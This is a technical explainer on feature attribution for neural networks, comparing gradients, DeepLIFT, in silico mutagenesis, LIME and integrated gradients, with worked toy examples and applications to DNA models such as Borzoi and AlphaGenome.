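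Attention weights in language models can saturate too. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and the first token's match with the query is 10 points higher, which gives it a weight of 0.99995. If a different word reversed the difference to −10, the weight would fall by nearly 1, but multiplying the starting slope by the 20-point change predicts a fall of only 0.0009. *AtP* (2024), which uses gradients to estimate how much each internal component of a language model matters, found that this saturation made important components look unimportant. It corrects for this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the later layers.

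Max-pooling is common in DNA models. A convolutional filter slides along the sequence and measures how well each stretch matches its pattern, and a pooling layer keeps only the best match in each window. If two stretches in a window match with strengths of 3.0 and 2.9, the stronger one receives all the gradient. Destroying it would lower the pooled value by only 0.1, because the other match would take its place, but the gradient implies a drop of the full 3.0. A mutation that weakened the stronger match to 2.8 would move the entire attribution score to the other site. *IG2* (2024) notes that scaling both inputs of a max function up from zero doesn't help, because the smaller input stays smaller throughout and never receives a gradient.

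Changing a whole character can also take a ReLU across its kink, the point where it switches on or off. For example, a ReLU detector that adds 1 for each correct letter of GATA and subtracts 3.5 outputs 0.5 for GATA and 0 for GATC. The gradient at GATA gives an estimated effect of −1 for changing the last letter to C, but the output falls by only 0.5. The gradient at GATC gives an estimate of 0 for the reverse change, although the output would rise by 0.5. A gradient map can therefore miss a variant that creates a new binding site, because the unit that would detect the site is still off.

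### How often networks saturate

Sundararajan and colleagues tested an image classifier by multiplying every pixel by a factor $\alpha$ and raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. For all thirty randomly chosen images, the top class's probability levelled off before the image reached full brightness, in most cases by about $\alpha = 0.2$. The logits levelled off too, so the final softmax was not the only cause. In a photograph of a reflex camera, most pixels with high gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those areas raised the probability from 0.9938 to 0.9966.

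They found the same in an LSTM language model. After "the shareholders claimed more", the model gave "than" a probability of 0.53, but the gradient score for "more" was only −0.0009. At that probability, the softmax factor *p*(1 − *p*) is close to its maximum of 0.25, so the flatness must arise earlier in the network.

Other networks saturate less. In a network that takes molecules with one-hot atom types as input, the flat region covered only the part of the path from 0.9 to 1. Shrikumar and colleagues (2017) concluded that saturation was uncommon in their handwritten-digit classifier, because averaging gradients along a path worked about as well as gradient times input. All of this evidence is somewhat indirect for sequences, because multiplying a one-hot row by 0.5 takes it off the simplex, and an output that is flat in that direction may still change when one letter replaces another.

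An accurate network may be flat around its inputs because, as Sundararajan and colleagues suggest, the gradients of important features are large early in training and shrink once the network has learned those features well. This would fit Valencia and Hendrix's finding that gradients approximated the effects of substitutions less accurately in their better RNA classifier.

A saliency map can still show a pattern when the output is saturated. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) scaled 2,500 images in the same way and split each path where the logit had made 90 per cent of its total change. For the network Inception-v3, this point was at $\alpha = 0.28$ on average. Gradients beyond it were smaller but far from zero, and they pointed in quite different directions from the earlier ones. Maps built from these later gradients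 looked noisier. In a test that deleted pixels in order of importance, they also separated important from unimportant pixels much less well, scoring 0.157 against 0.284 for maps built from the earlier gradients. A plain saliency map uses the gradient at the end of this flat stretch, so it can show a clear pattern that has little to do with the prediction.

### Rapidly changing gradients in deep networks

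A ReLU network is linear as long as the same units stay on. When a change in the input switches any unit on or off, the gradient jumps. The number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth, so a deep network's gradients at two different inputs may have little in common.

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) measured this in untrained networks that take one number and return one number. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise.

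Their explanation counts routes through the network. The gradient is a sum over all the paths from input to output on which every unit is on. For a typical pair of inputs, half the units in a layer are on for each input and a quarter are on for both. Half of the units that one input uses are therefore off for the other, and each extra layer halves the share of paths that the two have in common. After $L$ layers, the correlation between their gradients is

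$$\frac{1}{2^L}$$

which is about 0.001 for ten layers. Skip connections, another name for residual connections, slow the decline greatly. For a 100-layer network with skip connections, batch normalisation and scaled-down layers, the predicted correlation is 0.7.

It is unclear how much this matters for sequences. Replacing a letter is a large step in the input, so it may cross many kinks, making the slope at the start a poor guide to the slope further along. But the result applies to networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken during training. Two sequences that differ by one letter also share more active units than a typical pair does. Many DNA networks have only a few layers, and transformers have skip connections throughout, so their gradients are unlikely to come close to the white noise of the 24-layer example.

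### The missing GATA

Shrikumar and colleagues (2016) looked for these failures in a small DNA network. They planted patterns in random 200-letter sequences. Positive sequences contained both GATA and CAGATG, while negative sequences contained only one of them, once or twice. The network had 20 filters, each 15 letters long, followed by max-pooling over windows of 50 positions and two fully connected layers of 200 units. It ranked a random positive sequence above a random negative one about 91 per cent of the time. Most of its errors came from sequences where one of the patterns had also appeared by chance in the background.

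They then plotted the scores for a correctly classified positive sequence. Gradient times input highlighted CAGATG and missed GATA, while their own method, DeepLIFT, gave both patterns large scores.

A model whose output is the smaller of two motif strengths, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, explains this result. Like the AND model, it needs both motifs, but the AND model gives both features a high gradient. If the strengths are 0.9 and 0.7, the weaker motif has a gradient of 1 and the stronger one has a gradient of 0, because a small change in the stronger motif doesn't change the minimum. Removing the stronger motif would still reduce the output from 0.7 to 0. Unlike in the table above, the gradient here fails to reflect the effect of removing even a single motif.

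Another possible explanation is that some sequences contain extra copies of GATA by chance. If the four letters are equally common, any stretch of four has a 1 in 256 chance of spelling GATA, so about half of all random 200-letter sequences contain it. A positive sequence with an extra copy would act partly like the OR model. Max-pooling could add to the problem by passing gradient to only one of two copies in the same window. Switched-off units are a less likely cause, because the network used PReLU, which replaces the flat half of ReLU with a learned slope.

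The comparison uses one example sequence, so it shows that such a miss can happen but not how often. It also doesn't include a test that removes GATA and reruns the network, which would have shown how much this network relied on the motif.

### How DeepLIFT propagates differences

DeepLIFT compares the input with a reference input chosen by the user and explains the difference between the two outputs. The program runs the network on both and records how far each unit's value differs, written $\Delta$. It then works backwards from the output, as backpropagation does, but replaces each slope with a multiplier, the contribution of a unit divided by its difference from the reference. For a weighted sum, the multipliers are the weights. For a ReLU or a sigmoid with input $x$ and output $y$, the Rescale rule uses the average slope between the reference and the actual value:

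$$m = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}$$

Multiplying these along each path and adding up the products gives a multiplier for every input, just as the chain rule gives a gradient. The final scores always add up to the difference in output.

With a reference in which both features are absent, the sum inside the OR model's ReLU goes from 1 to −1, a change of −2, while $h$ goes from 1 to 0, a change of −1. DeepLIFT's multiplier is therefore 0.5, where the gradient was 0, and each feature scores 0.5. In the AND model, the sum goes from −1 to 1 and the output from 0 to 1, so the multiplier and both scores are again 0.5. DeepLIFT divides the output sensibly in both cases, but it gives the same map for OR and AND, so the reader still can't tell whether the features duplicate or depend on each other.

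DeepLIFT also handles the kink in a ReLU better than gradient times input. For a ReLU with a bias of −10 and an input of 10.1, the output is 0.1. Gradient times input assigns 10.1 to the input and −10 to the bias, but if the input were 9.9, its score would be 0. For the input of 10.1, DeepLIFT with a reference of 0 gives a score of 0.1.

The Rescale rule fails on $\min(x_1, x_2)$, where it assigns everything to the weaker feature, just as the gradient does. A network can compute this function as $x_1 - \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, in which $x_2$ partly cancels $x_1$ inside the ReLU. The 2017 version of DeepLIFT adds a rule called RevealCancel, which treats the positive and negative contributions separately and averages the effect of each with and without the other. For strengths of 0.9 and 0.7, the positive part contributes

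$$\tfrac12\big[(0.9 - 0) + (0.2 - 0)\big] = 0.55$$

to the ReLU, and the negative part contributes −0.35. Feature 1 therefore scores 0.9 − 0.55 = 0.35, and feature 2 also scores 0.35.

The 2017 paper tests these rules on simulated DNA with motifs for two proteins, GATA1 and TAL1. For the network output trained to recognise sequences containing both, gradient times input and the Rescale rule occasionally gave strong TAL1 matches a total score of zero or less. Using RevealCancel in the fully connected layer corrected this. Scores from gradient times input also jumped once a match reached a certain strength and hardly differed between stronger matches, as expected from the example with the bias of −10. As a result, some weak matches received unduly high scores.

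*Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (Ancona, Öztireli and Gross, 2019) repeated the benchmark using Shapley values as the standard of comparison. A Shapley value is the average effect of adding a feature, over every order in which the features could be added. The paper estimated these values with about 800,000 sampling steps for each of 50 sequences. Among the methods that use only backward passes, a mixture of Rescale and RevealCancel came closest to the estimates. The paper's own method came closer, but it needs many more runs of the network.

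DeepLIFT has weaknesses too. Sundararajan and colleagues show that two networks with identical outputs for every input can get different DeepLIFT scores, because the rules depend on how the network is built. The scores also depend on the choice of reference. Shrikumar and colleagues used background letter frequencies or shuffled copies of the sequence, and *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) averages over ten shuffled copies that preserve the counts of neighbouring letter pairs. Max-pooling remains a problem, since the 2016 rule gives all the credit to the winning position and the 2017 paper leaves a better rule as an open question.

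### When a question about small changes is the right one

One can defend gradients on the grounds that they correctly describe how the output responds to small changes in the input and were never meant to measure a feature's contribution.

Some users need to know how the model responds to changes close to the current sequence. These include people checking whether a prediction is fragile, and attackers or protein designers looking for the next useful substitution, who can recompute the gradient after each step. The blank map of the OR model can also be correct. If a person has two working GATA sites and a variant damages one, the model predicts no effect, so a geneticist asking about that variant in that genome should get a score of zero.

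The reply works less well for someone who wants to know why a sequence is active, since "neither site matters" is a poor answer when the two sites together account for all the activity. It also doesn't cover cases where the gradient mispredicts the effect of a single substitution, as it does at a kink or in a saturated attention head.

### Signs of saturation

Several symptoms are visible without any special tools:

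- The model is confident, but the map of its logit is close to zero everywhere. With a probability as the target, the final sigmoid or softmax may be the only cause.
- A motif scores highly in sequences with one copy and hardly at all in sequences with two.
- Replacing one copy of a repeated motif lowers the output only a little but makes the other copy's scores rise. If each site has a strength of 0.8 in the OR model, removing one lowers the output from 1 to 0.8 and raises the slope for the other from 0 to 1.
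- Removing the highlighted characters barely affects the prediction, as with the pixels around the camera.
- The output levels off well before the end of the path from a baseline to the input. Miglani and colleagues recommend plotting both the output and the size of the gradient along this path.

A total far above the output can point to features that are needed jointly, although biases also cause such gaps.

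*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) automates part of this check for the internal components of language models. It estimates every component's effect from the gradient, flags suspect estimates with a reliability score, and uses a second-order term, which measures how the gradient changes, to correct only the flagged estimates. Whether this term helps depends on the shape of the function. For features that are 0 or 1, the smooth function $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ gives the same outputs as the OR model. Its gradients are also 0 when both features are present, but its second-order term correctly predicts that removing both lowers the output by 1. In $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, all derivatives are zero at that input, so the correction would change nothing.

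## Comparison with substituting and deleting characters

Many of the failures described so far arise because a gradient map uses a slope to predict the effect of a large change. Perturbation methods make the change and run the network again, so they need no derivatives. However, every altered sequence needs its own run, which can mean millions of runs for long DNA or for text. Perturbation methods also share one of the gradient's worst failures, which is that a feature with a working duplicate can score zero.

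### Ways to alter a sequence

ISM, which substitutes one character at a time, is the natural choice for genetic variants.

Deleting a character moves every later one by one place, which in DNA changes the distances between motifs. A network with a fixed input length also needs an extra letter at the end. Deleting either A from GAAT gives GAT, so neighbouring copies of a letter always get the same score. *Multi-scale dissection, compaction and derivatization of mammalian developmental enhancers* describes using deletion to shorten enhancers, stretches of DNA that raise a gene's activity. The researchers scored every single-letter deletion of a 300-letter enhancer with ChromBPNet, a network that predicts how accessible DNA is to proteins. They made the deletion that most increased the predicted accessibility and repeated this until no letters were left. This takes up to 300 + 299 + … + 1 =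 45,150 runs per enhancer.

Masking, or occlusion, replaces a character or a window of characters with a neutral filler, such as a row of zeros or a special mask token. It measures how much the output depends on the masked part, without specifying other characters in its place.

Another option is to replace a window with random letters or with a shuffled copy of its own letters. A dinucleotide shuffle breaks up motifs but preserves the window's general composition, because it keeps the count of each pair of neighbouring letters. A replacement can create a motif by accident, so it's safer to average over several replacements. For example, a random stretch of 50 letters contains GATA about one time in six.

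LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, changes many characters or words at once. It makes random copies of the input with some features removed, runs the network on each copy, and fits a linear model to the outputs. Let $z_{k,i}$ be 1 if copy $k$ still contains feature $i$ and 0 if not. LIME chooses a constant $c$ and scores $a_i$ to minimise

$$\sum_k \pi_k\Big(f(X_k) - c - \sum_i a_i z_{k,i}\Big)^2$$

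The weight $\pi_k$ is larger for copies that are closer to the original.

For example, a model might output 1 if both words of the phrase "not bad" are present and 0 otherwise. Deleting words gives four possible copies, including the original and the empty phrase. If all four are weighted equally, the best linear fit has a constant of −0.25 and gives each word a score of 0.5. It predicts 0.75 for the full phrase instead of 1, because no linear model can fit all four outputs.

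Nagai and colleagues describe SQUID, which applies the same idea to DNA. It fits a simple model to the network's predictions for many mutated copies of a sequence. This model can include interactions between positions as well as separate scores for each position. SQUID requires so much computation that it is limited to small regions of the genome.

All these methods use only the model's outputs. Schreiber, Nair and colleagues (2022) point out in *Accelerating in silico saturation mutagenesis using compressed sensing* that the model therefore doesn't have to be continuous or differentiable. A user can apply these methods to decision trees or to a model on someone else's server.

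### How many runs each method needs

Trying every single-character substitution takes $3L$ model runs for DNA of length $L$, $19L$ for a protein and $(V-1)L$ for text with a vocabulary of $V$ tokens. The table gives the number of altered sequences for three examples, assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens for the text.

| Method | DNA, 200 letters | Protein, 300 amino acids | Text, 1,000 tokens |
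|---|---|---|---|
| Every single substitution | 600 | 5,700 | about 100 million |
| Every single deletion or mask | 200 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Every pair of deletions or masks | 19,900 | 44,850 | 499,500 |
| Every pair of substitutions | 179,100 | about 16 million | about 5 × 10¹⁵ |

LIME runs the model once on each perturbed copy of the input, and the user chooses the number of copies, often in the thousands. A gradient map of one output takes one forward and one backward pass in all three examples. For text, the vocabulary is too large to try every substitution, but deletion is still practical.

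Nair, Shrikumar and Kundaje timed several methods on three DNA networks in *fastISM*. Basset and Factorized Basset predict whether DNA is accessible, and each had one output in this test. BPNet predicts a protein's binding at every position, so it had 1,001 outputs for 1,000 letters. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over a series of inputs, used 50 inputs. The times are in seconds per 100 sequences of 1,000 letters.

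| Method | Basset | Factorized Basset | BPNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ISM | 27.36 | 68.97 | 46.09 |
| fastISM | 2.70 | 5.47 | 28.97 |
| Gradient times input | 0.04 | 0.09 | 41.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.34 | 4.82 | 4,399 |

On Basset, gradient times input was almost 700 times faster than standard ISM. The gap widens for longer sequences because doubling the length doubles both the number of altered sequences and the computation each one requires. At 2,000 letters, standard ISM took 100.44 seconds, nearly four times as long as it took at 1,000.

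With BPNet, the advantage almost disappears because the gradient methods need a separate backward pass for each of the 1,001 outputs. Integrated gradients took about 150 times as long as fastISM, but gradient times input took only 1.4 times as long. Nair and colleagues' claim that fastISM far surpasses gradient-based methods on such networks is therefore true of integrated gradients but not of gradient times input. A user who needs only one summary of the BPNet output can compute its gradient in a single backward pass.

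### fastISM and Yuzu

Both fastISM and Yuzu, the method that Schreiber and colleagues propose, speed up ISM by avoiding repeated work in convolutional layers. Standard ISM recomputes every position in these layers for each changed letter, even though each output depends only on a short stretch of the layer's input. In Basset, the first layer's filters are 19 letters wide, so changing one letter affects 19 of the layer's 1,000 positions. After pooling, the change affects 12 of 333 positions in the second layer and 8 of 83 in the third.

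fastISM runs the original sequence once and stores the intermediate results. For each mutation, it recomputes only the affected positions and takes the rest from storage, so it produces the same scores as standard ISM. For the Basset example, this cuts the work per mutation from about 271 million operations to 15.5 million. About 5 million of these are in the fully connected layers, where a single mutation can affect everything.

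fastISM was 10 times faster than standard ISM on Basset at 1,000 letters and 15 times faster at 2,000. The speed-up grows with sequence length because the stretch affected by a mutation stays the same size. On BPNet, fastISM was only 1.6 and 2.1 times faster, because the network's widely spaced filters spread a mutation's effect over much of the sequence. A transformer would probably gain even less, since every position can affect every other from the first attention layer onwards.

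Schreiber and colleagues note that fastISM still performs as many convolutions as before, only on shorter pieces, and that it needs large batches to be faster. Yuzu reduces the number of convolutions. Because convolution is linear, the network can process the differences between several mutants and the original as a sum. For example, with a 19-letter filter, a mutation at position 100 affects positions 91–109 and one at position 500 affects positions 491–509. One convolution on the sum of the two differences gives both results, which can be told apart by position.

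For mutations whose effects overlap, Yuzu uses compressed sensing, a technique for recovering many measurements, most of them zero, from a few mixtures of them. Laboratories do something similar when they test pooled samples and identify infected people from which pools test positive. The number of forward passes through the convolutions therefore does not depend on sequence length. Schreiber and colleagues report that Yuzu makes ISM more than ten times faster on several common genomics networks, with larger gains for longer sequences and more complex convolutions. Like fastISM, it requires layers in which each output depends on only part of the input.

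### Redundant features and ISM

Faster versions of ISM still fail when sites are redundant. In the OR model, where either of two sites is enough, ISM gives both sites a score of zero, as the gradient does.

Removing both sites reveals the effect. LIME also finds it, because some of its copies lack both features:

| Method | OR model | AND model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of each feature | 0 | 1 |
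| Fall in output when one feature is removed | 0 | 1 |
| Fall in output when both are removed | 1 | 1 |
| LIME score of each feature, equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME score of each feature, closer copies weighted more | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The last row uses weights of 1 for the original, ½ for each copy with one feature removed and ¼ for the copy with both removed. Giving even less weight to the copy with both removed would bring LIME's scores closer to those for single deletions, and they would again fail to show the redundancy in the OR model. The user chooses the weights, so two LIME maps of the same prediction can differ without either being wrong.

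Testing every pair of substitutions takes 179,100 runs for 200 letters of DNA, and a sequence with three working copies of a motif would require testing triples. *ENNGene*, which presents a tool for building neural networks for genomics, notes that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of letters changed together. Researchers therefore usually alter only part of a sequence, chosen at random or because it contains a known motif, and may miss important parts elsewhere.

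Replacing whole windows takes fewer runs. Dividing 200 letters into 20 windows gives 190 pairs, or 1,900 runs with ten shuffles per pair. A single window is enough if both copies lie inside it. But windows give less detail, and a window's score is zero if it contains one motif that raises the output and another that lowers it by the same amount.

Linder, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) met this problem in *Predicting RNA-seq coverage from DNA sequence as a unifying model* with Borzoi, a network that predicts how much RNA cells make from each part of a 524,000-letter stretch of DNA. In the region after a gene's protein-coding part, signals in the sequence determine where the RNA ends. ISM missed some of these signals because other parts of the sequence often compensated for a mutated letter, an effect they call buffering. They therefore used shuffled windows as their main method in this region.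 Buffering caused less trouble around splice junctions, where the cell cuts and joins RNA, so they kept ISM there.

Inserting a feature can also expose redundancy. Nagai and colleagues explain that removing a feature tests whether it is necessary, while adding it to random sequences tests whether it is sufficient. Each site is sufficient but not necessary in the OR model, and necessary but not sufficient in the AND model, so the two tests together can distinguish the models, which LIME with equal weights could not. Insertion takes one run with the feature and one without it for each random background, and averaging over many backgrounds reduces the influence of accidental motifs, but the user needs to know which feature to insert.

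### Inputs unlike the training data

Perturbation methods are often criticized for giving the network inputs it was never trained to handle. Deleting "the" from "I hate the movie" leaves "I hate movie", which is rare in ordinary text. Replacing the word with a vector of zeros may give the network an input that doesn't correspond to any token. If the output changes, the cause may be the missing word or the unusual input, and the score doesn't separate the two. The choice of replacement can matter a great deal. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues described earlier, large differences between methods almost vanished when padding tokens replaced vectors of zeros.

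This problem is less severe for DNA, because any string of A, C, G and T is possible, whereas most strings of words are nonsense. Single-letter substitutions are also the most common difference between two people's genomes, and one substitution in a 1,000-letter sequence leaves the other 999 letters unchanged. But most DNA networks are trained on a reference genome, so their training data contain few variants of any sequence. Nagai and colleagues warn that networks with good accuracy on natural sequences can behave inconsistently on mutated ones.

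AlphaGenome, a DNA model from Google DeepMind, provides some evidence that training on mutated sequences helps a network predict the effects of real variants. In *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026) first trained a group of networks on laboratory data, then trained a single network to reproduce the group's predictions on randomly mutated sequences. When they left out the mutations, the final network's score for predicting whether a variant raises or lowers a gene's activity fell by 0.06, and its scores on three other tasks fell by 0.01 to 0.015. The mutations helped even though the networks that supplied the target predictions had not been trained on mutated sequences.

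For text, one remedy is to use plausible replacements instead of a blank. A language model supplies the probability $p(b)$ of each token $b$ at position $l$, given the rest of the text, and the score is

$$f(X) - \sum_b p(b)\, f\big(X^{(l\to b)}\big)$$

Suppose a classifier gives a film review containing the word "awful" a 0.1 chance of being positive. The plausible replacements for "awful" are "terrible", with probability 0.6 and an output of 0.1, and "great", with probability 0.4 and an output of 0.8. Their weighted average output is 0.38, so the score for "awful" is 0.1 − 0.38 = −0.28. In practice, a program might sample 20 replacements per token instead of trying the whole vocabulary.

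When a language model chooses the replacement words, the inputs look natural, but the score measures what a word adds to its context. In "the United States of America", the language model would almost always replace "States" with "States", so the word's score would be near zero even if the classifier relied on it. Plausible replacements can therefore give redundant words low scores, just as single deletions do.

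Soft masking weakens a token instead of removing it, for example by shrinking its embedding $e_l$ by a fraction $\varepsilon$. The input stays closer to the original, although the shrunken vector still isn't the embedding of any real token. If $\delta_l$ is the gradient with respect to the embedding, then for a small $\varepsilon$ the output falls by about

$$\varepsilon\,(\delta_l \cdot e_l)$$

Dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives gradient times input. Soft masking therefore lies between gradient times input and full masking. Making the change smaller reintroduces the gradient's problems with saturation and normalisation.

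A third remedy is to include masked inputs in training. BERT's pretraining already does this, because its task is to fill in masked words. But after fine-tuning on complete reviews, a BERT classifier may no longer handle masks in the same way.

### Which methods Borzoi and AlphaGenome use

In the supplement to *Predicting RNA-seq coverage from DNA sequence as a unifying model*, Linder and colleagues say they generally prefer ISM for studying variants and small regions with Borzoi, because it compares the original sequence with another valid one. They use gradients to discover motifs anywhere in the input, while recognising that these may be miscalibrated. ISM would take about 1.6 million runs per gene, or nearly 8 billion for the 5,000 genes they studied. Gradients needed one backward pass per gene for each of five tissues, or 25,000 passes for each trained copy of Borzoi.

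The gradient and ISM maps had a rank correlation of 0.72 in windows of 192 letters around the most important positions. This is good enough for finding motifs, particularly when software pools thousands of maps, but individual scores could still be quite inaccurate. Agreement may also be worse away from the strongest signals, where noise makes up more of the map.

Linder and colleagues also used gradients to find which enhancers control which gene. A single gradient map covers all the candidate enhancers for a gene, whereas shuffling them requires at least one model run per candidate. They also tried shuffling, which let them measure the total change in predicted RNA and how it varied along the gene. *Predicting cell type-specific coverage profiles from DNA sequence* introduces a successor, Borzoi Prime, and also relies on perturbation. The researchers mutated whole regions at the ends of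 genes to find what determines where RNA ends in different cell types.

Avsec and colleagues mostly use ISM to explain AlphaGenome's predictions, though they use an input-gradient score to link enhancers to genes. AlphaGenome reads a million letters and predicts 5,930 sets of human measurements. One run takes less than a second on an NVIDIA H100 and scores a variant on all of them. This speed makes ISM practical for small regions. In one of their examples, the 20-letter window around a variant needs only 60 substitutions. Testing every substitution in the whole input would take around five weeks at one second per run.

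One of their examples shows the value of running ISM on both versions of a sequence. In some leukaemias, a small insertion near the gene TAL1 increases the gene's activity. In the normal sequence, no single substitution within 40 letters of the site changed the predicted activity. After the insertion, ISM highlighted a new motif at the site and a second one nearby. The second motif affected the prediction only when the first was present, as in the AND model, so ISM on the normal sequence did not detect it.

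Other researchers use AlphaGenome in a similar way. *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* limits ISM to 170 letters around each variant, the length of the DNA pieces in the accompanying laboratory experiment. This takes 510 substitutions per variant, although the model still processes a million letters for each substitution.

*Context-aware sequence-to-function model of human gene regulation* gives two other reasons for preferring perturbation. The researchers replaced likely protein-binding sites with random DNA in 50 sequences and ran their model, Corgi+, for five cell types. A gradient requires a single target score, so they would have had to combine the outputs and would not have seen which parts changed. Combining the outputs can also obscure the direction of the effects, because positive and negative changes can cancel when added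 together, while absolute values discard the direction. A separate backward pass for each part of the output would avoid both problems but take much longer.

### Choosing between gradients and perturbation

If the model is available only through a server that returns predictions, perturbation is the only option. If the weights are available, the choice depends mainly on the number of runs. Full substitution takes $(A-1)L$ runs per sequence, where $A$ is the alphabet size and $L$ is the sequence length. At the speeds measured for Basset, 100,000 sequences of 1,000 letters would take about 7.6 hours with standard ISM, 45 minutes with fastISM and 40 seconds with gradient times input.

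| Situation | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Predictions only, DNA or protein | ISM, limited to a window if the sequence is long |
| Predictions only, text | Delete or replace one word or phrase at a time |
| Weights available, up to a few thousand letters, affordable number of runs | ISM on every sequence, with fastISM or Yuzu for convolutional networks |
| Weights available, too many sequences for ISM | Gradients for all of them, ISM on a sample to check the match |
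| Weights available, hundreds of thousands of letters | Gradients for the whole input, then ISM around the highest scores |
| Weights available, text | Gradients for all tokens, then replace the highest-scoring words |
| Separate maps needed for thousands of outputs | ISM, even if the weights are available |

Using gradients to choose where to run ISM can miss redundant features, because both methods may give them a score of zero. Shuffling the sequence one window at a time can reveal some of these features with few model runs. With windows of 1,000 letters, Borzoi's input needs only about 524 runs per round of shuffling, and the user can then run ISM on any window that changes the output when shuffled. If redundant copies of a feature lie in different windows, the user has to shuffle several windows together or insert one copy into random DNA.

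## Comparison with integrated gradients and other path methods

A gradient measures how the output responds to a very small change in the input, while ISM measures the effect of the full change. Integrated gradients (IG) averages the gradient over small steps from a baseline input to the real sequence, so the scores add up to the difference in output between the two, even when the output is saturated. But the intermediate inputs are mixtures of characters that the network was never trained on, and on DNA, IG sometimes does worse than gradient times input.

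### The formula and the procedure

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the straight line from a baseline $X'$ to the input $X$. A fraction $\alpha$ of the way along, the network's input is $X' + \alpha(X - X')$. For a one-hot table, the score of character $a$ at position $l$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_{l,a} = (X_{l,a} - X'_{l,a}) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial X_{l,a}}\big(X' + \alpha (X - X')\big)\, d\alpha$$

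The integral is the average gradient along the line. A program approximates it with $m$ evenly spaced points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{l,a} \approx (X_{l,a} - X'_{l,a})\; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} G_{l,a}\big(X' + \tfrac{k}{m}(X - X')\big)$$

The procedure is:

1. Choose a target score and a baseline table of the same shape as the input.
2. Build the $m$ mixtures of baseline and input.
3. Run the network forward and backward on each mixture.
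4. Average the $m$ gradient tables and multiply the result, entry by entry, by $X - X'$.
5. Add up each row to get one score per position.
6. Compare the total of the scores with $f(X) - f(X')$.

With $m = 1$, the only point is the input itself, and the formula becomes the gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and the baseline. This is gradient times input if the baseline is all zeros, and the mean-corrected score if every baseline row is uniform. Both maps therefore replace IG's average gradient with the gradient at the end of the path. They match full IG if the gradient is constant along the path.

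Gradient times input and integrated gradients give different scores for the ReLU unit that detects GATA by adding 1 for each correct letter and subtracting 3. The unit outputs 1 on GATA, but its gradient-times-input scores are 1 for each letter and add up to 4. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient along the path from all zeros to the sequence. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along this path, the ReLU receives $4\alpha - 3$, so the unit is active only for the last quarter. The average gradient is therefore 0.25 for each letter, and the four scores add up to the output of 1.

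### Completeness and the number of steps

The last step of the procedure works because IG has a property called completeness:

$$\sum_{l,a} \mathrm{IG}_{l,a} = f(X) - f(X')$$

To first order, a small step along the path changes the output by the sum, over all input entries, of the gradient times the step in that entry. Adding up these changes along the whole path gives the total change in output. The proof only requires the function to be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere, so it still holds for functions with kinks. Networks built from ReLUs, sigmoids and pooling layers meet this condition.

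The sum over $m$ points approximates the integral. In the OR model, $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, the scores should add up to 1, but they add up to 0.8 with 5 points and 0.96 with 25. Using the middle of each interval instead of its end gives exactly 1 with 4 points.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximate the integral to within 5 per cent. They needed 100 to 1,000 for a translation system built from LSTMs, which they describe as highly non-linear. They recommend checking the total of the attributions for each use and adding steps if it is too far off. Each step requires another forward and backward pass, so a 50-step map takes about 50 times as much computation as gradient times input.

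A correct total shows that the program has approximated the integral well overall, but not that it has divided the output sensibly. For example, adding 10 × (the sum of the second row − 1) to the output of any DNA network changes no prediction for a real sequence. With an all-zero baseline, though, it raises the score at position 2 by 10. It also lowers the output for the baseline by 10, so the total still passes the check. A baseline whose rows sum to 1 avoids this problem, for the same reason that the mean correction does.

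### Integrated gradients on the OR and AND models

With a baseline of zeros, both features in the toy models rise together from 0 to 1. The table gives the output and its gradient with respect to each feature at four points on the path.

| $\alpha$ | OR output | OR gradient | AND output | AND gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
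| 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path in the OR model and for the second half in the AND model. Its average is 0.5 in both models, so IG gives each feature 0.5, and the scores now add up to the output.

But the two maps are now identical, as they were with DeepLIFT, so they don't show whether the features duplicate or depend on each other. Averaging the gradients over the steps discards this information, so it is worth keeping the gradients from each step. Gradients that are large early and vanish later suggest features that duplicate each other, while gradients that appear only late suggest features that work together. This is only a hint, because training does not determine how the network behaves between the baseline and the input.

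For a model that outputs the smaller of two motif strengths, IG fails as the gradient does. With strengths of 0.9 and 0.7, the second motif is weaker along the whole path, so it receives the full attribution of 0.7 and the first receives nothing. If this is why gradient times input missed GATA in Shrikumar and colleagues' experiment, IG from a zero baseline would have missed it too.

### Why a straight line?

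The baseline and the input can be joined by many other paths. For a path $\gamma(\alpha)$, the score of entry $i$ is

$$\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial \gamma_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha$$

Every such path method satisfies completeness, but different paths can divide the output differently. If $x_1$ rises from 0 to 1 before $x_2$ starts to move, the output of the OR model reaches 1 during the first move, so $x_1$ scores 1 and $x_2$ scores 0. The output of the AND model rises only during the second move, so the scores are reversed. Comparing the two orders therefore distinguishes the models, because the credit goes to the feature that moves first in OR and the one that moves last in AND. Averaging over all orders gives the Shapley value, which is 0.5 for each feature in both models.

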